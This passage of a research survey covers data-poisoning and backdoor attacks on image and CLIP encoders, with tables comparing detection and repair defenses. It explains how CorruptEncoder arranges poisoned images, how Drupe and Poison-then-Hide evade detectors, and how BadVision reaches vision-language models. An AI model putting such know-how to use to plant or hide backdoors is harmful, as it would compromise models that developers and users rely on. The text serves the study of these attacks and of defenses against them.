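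Zhang and colleagues identified a different weakness in each earlier attack. Saha and colleagues had pasted the trigger onto hundreds of images of the target class, so both crops came from the same picture and training linked the trigger only weakly to the class. CTRL, whose trigger is invisible, depended heavily on the trigger's strength and did poorly on a large dataset. PoisonedEncoder used whole reference images, so training also tied the trigger to their backgrounds, and nobody had worked out how best to arrange the reference image and the trigger.

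In CorruptEncoder, the attacker cuts out the object, such as a dog, and pastes it with the trigger onto unrelated background pictures. Zhang and colleagues then looked for the arrangement that maximizes

$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

where s is the side length of a crop and S is the largest possible value. The first probability, p₁, is that one crop lies entirely inside the object. The second, p₂, is that the other crop contains the whole trigger without touching the object.

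The CorruptEncoder paper proves that the object should go in a corner and the trigger in the center of the remaining space. When the two are side by side, the background should be as high as the object and, according to numerical calculations, about twice as wide. Suppose the object is 1 by 1, the background is 2 wide and 1 high, the trigger has sides of 0.2 and the crops have sides of 0.5. The chance p₁ that one crop falls inside the object is then 1/3, the chance p₂ that the other contains the whole trigger is 0.12, and their product is 0.04. If the background is also 2 high, the product falls to about 0.004, because more crops land on parts of the image that don't help the attacker.

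Zhang and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet100-A, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and planted 650 images, a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent. CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder used three reference images, and the other two attacks used 650. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three trials. ImageNet100-B contains 100 other classes, and the last two tasks are recognizing pet breeds and kinds of flowers.

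| Downstream task | CorruptEncoder | PoisonedEncoder | CTRL | Saha and colleagues | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100-A | 96.2 | 76.7 | 28.8 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet100-B | 89.9 | 53.2 | 20.5 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Pets | 72.1 | 45.8 | 35.4 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Flowers | 89.0 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

CorruptEncoder's success rate was 20 to 45 points higher than PoisonedEncoder's, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed within about one point of the clean encoder's. Only one of the four tasks in this table reached the success rate of over 90 percent that Zhang and colleagues claim. The results also varied with the target class. With Rottweilers as the target class in ImageNet100-B, CorruptEncoder succeeded 90.6 percent of the time and PoisonedEncoder 7.3 percent.

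Like BadEncoder, CorruptEncoder fails if the downstream classifier does not recognize the reference object. An extended version, CorruptEncoder+, therefore uses some of the planted images to combine a reference image with other pictures of the target class, so that the encoder learns to give the reference image features closer to those of its class. With five such pictures and the same total number of planted images, the success rate on the pets task rose from 72.1 to 93.6 percent.

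### Weaker results from other teams

Other researchers have had less success with these attacks. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, tested CorruptEncoder+ on ImageNet-100 to compare it with their own attack, using the original reference images and a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent. It succeeded 55.1 percent of the time with MoCo v2, the training method that Zhang and colleagues had mainly used, and 20.4 to 42.1 percent of the time with three others. However, Chen and colleagues also found that Saha and colleagues' attack succeeded 50.9 percent of the time with MoCo v2, while Zhang and colleagues had measured 5.5 percent. Among other differences, Chen and colleagues used a larger trigger and rescaled the feature vectors before classification. Such choices can apparently change success rates by tens of percentage points in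 either direction, so rankings based on one team's experiments are unreliable.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, got even lower figures. On CIFAR10, with a poisoning rate of 1 percent and "truck" as the target class, neither PoisonedEncoder nor CorruptEncoder exceeded the 10 percent expected by chance with any of four training methods. Dai and colleagues think both attacks depend on the target class being absent from the training data, because many clean pictures of trucks would otherwise interfere with the link between the class and the trigger.

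That explanation cannot be complete. On ImageNet100-A, the target class was in the training data, and Zhang and colleagues still reported 96.2 percent. Liu and colleagues' attack on STL10 also used an encoder trained on CIFAR10, which shares nine of STL10's ten classes. But Dai and colleagues tested backdoors, so their result does not directly contradict the success rates for single target inputs. CIFAR10's small images may have contributed to CorruptEncoder's failure, but their experiment does not isolate the cause.

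### Captions as a bridge to the target class

Zhang and colleagues also adapted CorruptEncoder to image-text training. Carlini and Terzis's earlier backdoor tied the trigger to captions naming the target class. It works only if the model learns from other data what that class looks like. Zhang and colleagues used half of their planted pairs to supply this information, giving pictures of the object the same kinds of captions so that the captions link the trigger to the object.

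They trained CLIP-style encoders on 500,000 image-caption pairs, planted 500 pairs (0.1 percent) and trained downstream classifiers on the image vectors.

| Target class | Carlini and Terzis, success rate (%) | CorruptEncoder, success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 94.0 | 97.7 |
| Ski mask | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| Rottweiler | 0 | 57.0 |
| Komondor | 0 | 60.9 |
| Lorikeet | 0.1 | 89.0 |

The two attacks did about equally well on street signs and ski masks, but differed widely on two dog breeds and a parrot that the training data rarely included. CLIP's training set is 800 times larger and probably contains many captioned images of Rottweilers, so the extra pairs would matter less there, except for very rare classes.

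### Localized cropping

Defenders can try to remove the planted images or change how the encoder is trained. Zhang and colleagues tested PatchSearch, which searches the training data for images with a trigger patch. It found 83.7 percent of the images planted in Saha and colleagues' attack but only 37.1 percent of CorruptEncoder's. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the patch with a large, faint pattern, PatchSearch found 2.7 percent of the planted images, although the attack's success rate also fell from 89.9 to 71.7 percent.

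A new way of cropping, called localized cropping, worked better. The developer takes the first crop at random, enlarges that region slightly and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged region. The two crops are close together, so one rarely shows the object while the other shows the trigger. With a 20 percent enlargement, CorruptEncoder's success rate on ImageNet100-B fell from 89.9 to 0.9 percent, the same as for a clean encoder trained this way. CorruptEncoder+'s fell from 97.8 to 0.8 percent.

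The defense reduced a clean encoder's accuracy from 60.8 to 56.2 percent. A developer would pay that 4.6-point cost whether or not anyone had planted images. Allowing more distance between the crops recovers the accuracy but also lets the attack back in:

| Enlargement of the first crop | Accuracy under attack (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 55.7 | 0.8 |
| 20 percent | 56.3 | 0.9 |
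| 30 percent | 58.5 | 17.1 |
| 50 percent | 61.0 | 84.1 |
| Ordinary random cropping | 61.2 | 89.9 |

Localized cropping still loses much less accuracy than giving up random cropping, which reduced a clean encoder's accuracy to 32.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a new encoder is trained to match the compromised one's outputs on clean images. Distillation with clean images equal to 20 percent of the training data cut the attack's success rate to 1.0 percent and kept accuracy at 58.7 percent, slightly higher than with localized cropping. With 5 percent, accuracy fell to 49.4 percent.

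Localized cropping works against CorruptEncoder because that attack keeps the trigger and the object apart. Saha and colleagues put the trigger on the object, so two neighboring crops can both contain the trigger, and the defense may do little against their attack. Zhang and colleagues reported results for localized cropping only against CorruptEncoder and CorruptEncoder+.

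## Detection, repair and new attacks, 2023 to November 2026

Localized cropping helps only developers who train their own encoders. A customer who downloads a finished encoder has to find out whether it contains a backdoor, usually without knowing which task the attacker targeted. Since 2023, researchers have developed ways to inspect the encoder itself, repair it, and check each incoming image.

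### Scanning the encoder with DECREE

Feng and colleagues based their detector, DECREE, on a side effect of attacks like BadEncoder. An encoder that gives every triggered image nearly the same vector as the reference input also gives those images nearly the same vector as each other. They measured the average cosine similarity among 1,024 CIFAR10 images:

| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
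|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

A defender does not know the trigger, so DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that makes images crowd together like this. The pattern has a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel to replace (from 0 to 1), and replacement colors t. If f is the encoder, s is cosine similarity and x ⊕ (m, t) is an image with the pattern added, the search over a batch of N images is

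$$\min_{m,t}\ \|m\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} s\big(f(x_p \oplus (m,t)),\, f(x_q \oplus (m,t))\big) > 0.99$$

where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values. With a clean encoder, the pattern has to cover much of the picture before different images get such similar vectors. With a backdoored one, a small patch is enough. DECREE divides the size of the pattern by the largest possible size and reports a backdoor if the result is below 0.1. For BadEncoder with "truck" as the target class, the average was 0.056. The real trigger would score 0.098, so the search had found a smaller pattern with the same effect.

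DECREE needs no labels, no downstream classifier and no knowledge of the target class. It normally uses 1,000 images, but 50 gave almost the same result. The images don't have to come from the encoder's training data.

Feng and colleagues tested the detector on 444 encoders, 111 clean and 333 backdoored. It caught 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. On CLIP, it caught all 36 encoders attacked with BadEncoder and 33 of the 36 attacked with Carlini and Terzis's method, with no false alarms. However, the test included BadEncoder's encoders only if the attack succeeded at least 99 percent of the time, so the results apply to strong backdoors. The CLIP encoders also all came from further training of a single downloaded model, so they vary less than independently trained encoders would.

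DECREE detected CorruptEncoder, with a score of about 0.08, but missed CTRL and the attack by Saha and colleagues, which both scored about 0.23. Saha and colleagues' attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time in this test, so there was little crowding to detect. DECREE searches for a small patch, but CTRL's trigger covers the whole image. An attacker who knew how DECREE worked could also evade it, but doing so reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7 to 69.9 percent.

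Feng and colleagues also retested Neural Cleanse, which had missed all three backdoored classifiers in Jia and colleagues' experiments. They attacked one encoder with the digit "one" from SVHN as the target and built three classifiers on it. Neural Cleanse flagged the SVHN classifier, with an anomaly index of 2.18, but not those for STL10 (1.23) and GTSRB (1.49), neither of which includes the target class. In a separate speed comparison, again with SVHN as the attacked task, it missed only one backdoored encoder. Neural Cleanse can therefore work against BadEncoder, but the defender has to scan a classifier for the task that the attacker chose. It also cannot be used for zero-shot classification, which has no separately trained classifier to scan.

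### Repair after a reported error

A customer can use DECREE to identify an encoder to reject, but not to repair it. *Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) proposed a way to repair an encoder already in use. The repair begins when a customer notices a misclassified image and sends it to the encoder's provider, along with a correctly classified image of the same class.

The provider then retrains the encoder with three goals. The reported image should be classified correctly, other images should keep their classifications, and the trigger should stop working on any image. Let f be the backdoored encoder, f′ the repaired one, b the reported image, c the correctly classified one, V a set of clean unlabeled images that includes c, and t the provider's estimate of the trigger. With equal weights, the loss is

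$$L = -s\big(f'(b), f'(c)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x \in V} s\big(f'(x), f(x)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x \in V} s\big(f'(x \oplus t), f'(x)\big)$$

This is close to BadEncoder in reverse, because the last term pulls each triggered image's vector back toward the vector of the same image without the trigger.

To estimate the trigger, the provider covers one part of the reported image at a time and measures how much this changes the image's similarity to the correctly classified image. Covering the trigger has a large effect because the trigger makes the encoder's vectors for the two images differ. A clustering algorithm then divides the pixels into two groups by the size of this effect, and the provider treats the group with the larger effect as the trigger. This requires only the encoder and the two images, so the customer does not have to share the classifier.

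Liu and colleagues compared several repairs of an encoder trained on CIFAR10 and attacked with BadEncoder, using STL10 as the downstream task:

| Repair | Accuracy (%) | Success rate (%) | Accuracy on triggered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.46 | 99.82 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning on the reported pair | 69.61 | 40.57 | 32.50 |
| Fine-pruning | 71.92 | 6.65 | 61.97 |
| Mudjacking | 76.59 | 2.39 | 73.38 |

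Fine-pruning removes parts of the network that are inactive on a clean image and then retrains the rest on clean data. Its results were fairly close to Mudjacking's, but the reported image was still misclassified. The fine-tuning result is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, because the provider used only the two images from the report.

On CLIP, Mudjacking reduced BadEncoder's success rate from 99.92 to 0.42 percent on STL10 and from 100 to 3.48 percent on SVHN. Accuracy on STL10 fell by about one point, to 95.65 percent. Liu and colleagues needed 50,000 ImageNet images for this, a tiny fraction of the number used to train CLIP. They also used 50,000 for the CIFAR10 encoder, equal to the size of its training set, but found that results on STL10 leveled off at about 5,000.

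Repairing only the downstream classifier was less effective. When the customer added the reported image and its correct label to the training data and retrained the classifier, the attack's success rate fell to 0.44 percent. But the classifier labeled only 11 percent of triggered images correctly, because the encoder had already removed much of the information that distinguishes one triggered image from another.

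Mudjacking also depends on finding the trigger. When an encoder had two triggers, the provider needed a report about each. If the trigger was a faint pattern over the whole image, Mudjacking reduced the attack's success rate only from 83.14 to 59.82 percent. The rate fell to 7.35 percent when Liu and colleagues supplied the exact pattern, so the problem was in estimating the trigger rather than in the retraining.

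The larger practical problem is that somebody has to notice an attack before the method can be used. The method also assumes an honest provider, which excludes one of the two attackers that Jia and colleagues considered. Customers could run the repair without the provider if they had the encoder's weights, but not if they only had access through a cloud service.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

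A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without seeing a triggered image. CleanCLIP, which Hritik Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2023, continues CLIP's training on clean image-text pairs and adds self-supervised training for the image and text encoders separately. This is meant to break the link between the trigger and the target class.

*BadCLIP++*, a February 2026 paper in which Siyuan Liang and colleagues present their own attack on CLIP, also reports figures for BadEncoder. Before any defense, BadEncoder succeeded on 88.97 percent of triggered ImageNet pictures with a zero-shot classifier. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 53.21 percent, CleanCLIP to 15.23 percent, and CleanerCLIP, a later variant, to 32.69 percent. CleanCLIP also lowered accuracy from 58.63 to 53.17 percent, but CLIP without a backdoor lost more than four points under the same treatment, so most of the loss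 came from the fine-tuning and not from removing the backdoor.

MIMIC uses distillation, which had already worked against CorruptEncoder. It guides the new encoder's training with mutual information, a measure of how much one set of values reveals about another. MIMIC was less successful against a newer attack, Poison-then-Hide.

### Conflicting results on CLIP

The BadCLIP++ paper also contains the most serious challenge to BadEncoder's original results. Jia and colleagues had reported success rates above 99 percent for classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors. Liang and colleagues attacked a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, using "banana" as the main target class, and then trained a simple linear classifier on ImageNet without changing the encoder. BadEncoder almost completely failed:

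| Attack | Success rate, zero-shot (%) | Success rate, trained classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 88.97 | 1.38 |
| BadNets | 97.00 | 0.19 |
| Blended | 99.62 | 0.01 |
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 76.00 |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99 | 87.43 |

Liang and colleagues had a stake in this comparison, since the only two attacks that worked well with a trained ImageNet classifier were their own. Researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than into tuning the methods they compare it with.

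Nearly every other attack failed in the same way, which suggests that the setting explains much of the result. One possible reason is that a trigger can move an image's vector toward the text "banana" without moving it toward pictures of bananas, which would fool a zero-shot classifier but not a classifier trained on images. BadEncoder was designed to use a reference image, so in its original form it should avoid this problem. ImageNet's 1,000 classes may also require a more precise attack than the 10 to 43 classes in Jia and colleagues' tasks.

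Other experiments support the original figures. Liu and colleagues measured success rates of 99.92 and 100 percent on CLIP, although Gong worked on both that paper and BadEncoder. Feng and colleagues, at Purdue and Rutgers, used BadEncoder's published code to make 36 backdoored CLIP encoders, each reaching at least 99 percent on the attacked task. They kept only encoders that met this threshold, so their work shows that an attacker can achieve such rates, but not how often. BadEncoder probably works on CLIP under its original conditions, but its success seems to depend more on the target class, the task and the setup than Jia and colleagues' experiments indicated.

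The same paper reports that DECREE flagged only 20 percent of the CLIP encoders attacked with BadEncoder, compared with 100 percent in Feng and colleagues' test. If these backdoors were weaker, triggered images may have clustered less tightly, making the backdoors harder for DECREE to detect. Another detector, SEER, flagged 90 percent of the attacked encoders but also 10 percent of clean ones.

### Checking one image at a time

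A customer who cannot inspect or retrain the encoder can still check incoming images. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method for this that needs only the encoder and the image being checked.

BackdoorIDS divides the image into 256 patches, covers them one after another in random order and records the feature vector at each step. An ordinary image's vector changes gradually as more of it is covered. A triggered image's vector hardly changes at first, because the encoder is responding to the trigger and not the rest of the picture, then jumps once enough of the trigger is covered. BackdoorIDS measures the average distance among the first five vectors, multiplies it by a fixed factor and uses the result as the radius for a clustering algorithm. If the vectors form more than one cluster, it flags the image. It leaves out the last quarter of the sequence, since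 even an ordinary image's vector changes abruptly when the image is almost fully covered.

Huang and colleagues tested it against BadEncoder on SVHN:

| Method | Triggered images caught (%) | Clean images wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PatchProcessing | 84.32 | 22.73 |
| DeDe | 89.01 | 18.50 |
| BackdoorIDS | 95.78 | 17.38 |

DeDe trains a decoder to reconstruct images from the encoder's vectors and flags images it reconstructs badly. PatchProcessing drops or shuffles image patches and checks whether the predicted class changes.

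False alarms are a serious drawback for all three. In this test, 5 percent of the images carried the trigger. At that rate, out of 1,000 images, BackdoorIDS would catch about 48 of the 50 triggered ones and wrongly flag about 165 of the 950 clean ones, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be false. Where attacks are rarer, almost all of its warnings would be false. Huang and colleagues counted each flagged image as an error and found that the defense reduced BadEncoder's success rate from 99.48 to 4.53 percent but also lowered accuracy from 79.11 to 65.69 percent. A less sensitive setting gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

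Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, try to save the image instead of rejecting it. Their method, CLIPGuard, covers one part of the image at a time, like Mudjacking, to find the regions that most affect the vector. It then removes the suspicious regions and fills them in with plausible background. In their tests on CLIP encoders they had fine-tuned on poisoned data, it reduced attack success to 1.05 percent at best.

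The Platonic Defense, which Chen and colleagues released in June 2026, checks a suspect encoder's vectors against those from two trusted encoders. Large encoders trained separately tend to represent the same images as similar, so a vector that conflicts with those from the trusted encoders is suspicious. The vectors cannot be compared directly because each encoder has its own set of features. Chen and colleagues therefore train a network on clean images to predict whether the three encoders' vectors came from the same image. A related network can replace a suspicious vector with one that is consistent with the trusted encoders' vectors for that image.

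BadEncoder was one of seven attacks that Chen and colleagues tested on DINO, a self-supervised image encoder. On average across the seven, replacing the vectors reduced the attack success rate from 99.18 to 3.43 percent and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.60 to 66.49 percent, without lowering accuracy on clean ones. The recovered information must come mostly from the trusted encoders, since the attacked encoder's vectors were almost useless for triggered images. A customer starting a new project could build on a trusted encoder instead, so the defense makes more sense for a system that already depends on the suspect encoder and would be expensive to rebuild.

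### Attacks that weaken these defenses

Guanhong Tao and colleagues, some of whom had worked on DECREE, developed a distribution-preserving attack called Drupe, which makes the vectors of triggered images harder to distinguish from those of ordinary images. In Huang and colleagues' tests, DeDe detected 69.94 percent of Drupe's triggered images and BackdoorIDS detected 82.75 percent, both well below their results for BadEncoder. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different encoders and tasks. Many of the images that BackdoorIDS missed also failed to activate the backdoor, so only 7.59 percent of all triggered images both evaded BackdoorIDS and produced the attacker's answer.

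BadVision extends this kind of attack to vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model to describe pictures and answer questions about them. The attacker changes only the image encoder. Huang and colleagues measured a success rate of 99 percent on image captions from LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. BackdoorIDS detected 97 percent of the triggered images, but DeDe, whose decoder struggled with complex photographs, detected only 7 percent.

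Retraining the whole encoder used to be a stronger obstacle. For example, the Latent Backdoor Attack's success rate fell from 99 to 0 percent when the customer retrained every layer. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, November 2026) presented an attack that survives such retraining. The backdoor is inactive in the released encoder, so tests at that stage find little. It becomes active after the customer trains the whole model on clean data. In one experiment, the attacker prepared a ResNet-50 encoder with one collection of satellite images and the customer trained it on another. The trigger then changed the classifier's answer to "parking lot" for 87.46 percent of the images that showed something else.

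The attacker still has to anticipate the customer's task and collect some similar images. Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack works on unrelated tasks, and their results do not show that BadEncoder would survive the same retraining.

Jin and colleagues tested seven defenses against their attack, and six were inadequate: Neural Cleanse, DECREE, fine-pruning, MIMIC, DeDe and MARTINI, which reconstructs triggered images and retrains the model on them with correct labels. These six failed to remove the backdoor reliably, made the model much less useful, or stopped working once the customer had fine-tuned the model. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, searches for the trigger using images unrelated to the customer's task, then uses what it finds to repair the model. It detected and repaired the backdoor in CLIP, but it is designed only for CLIP models, so the ResNet and DINOv2 encoders in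 the study had no adequate defense.
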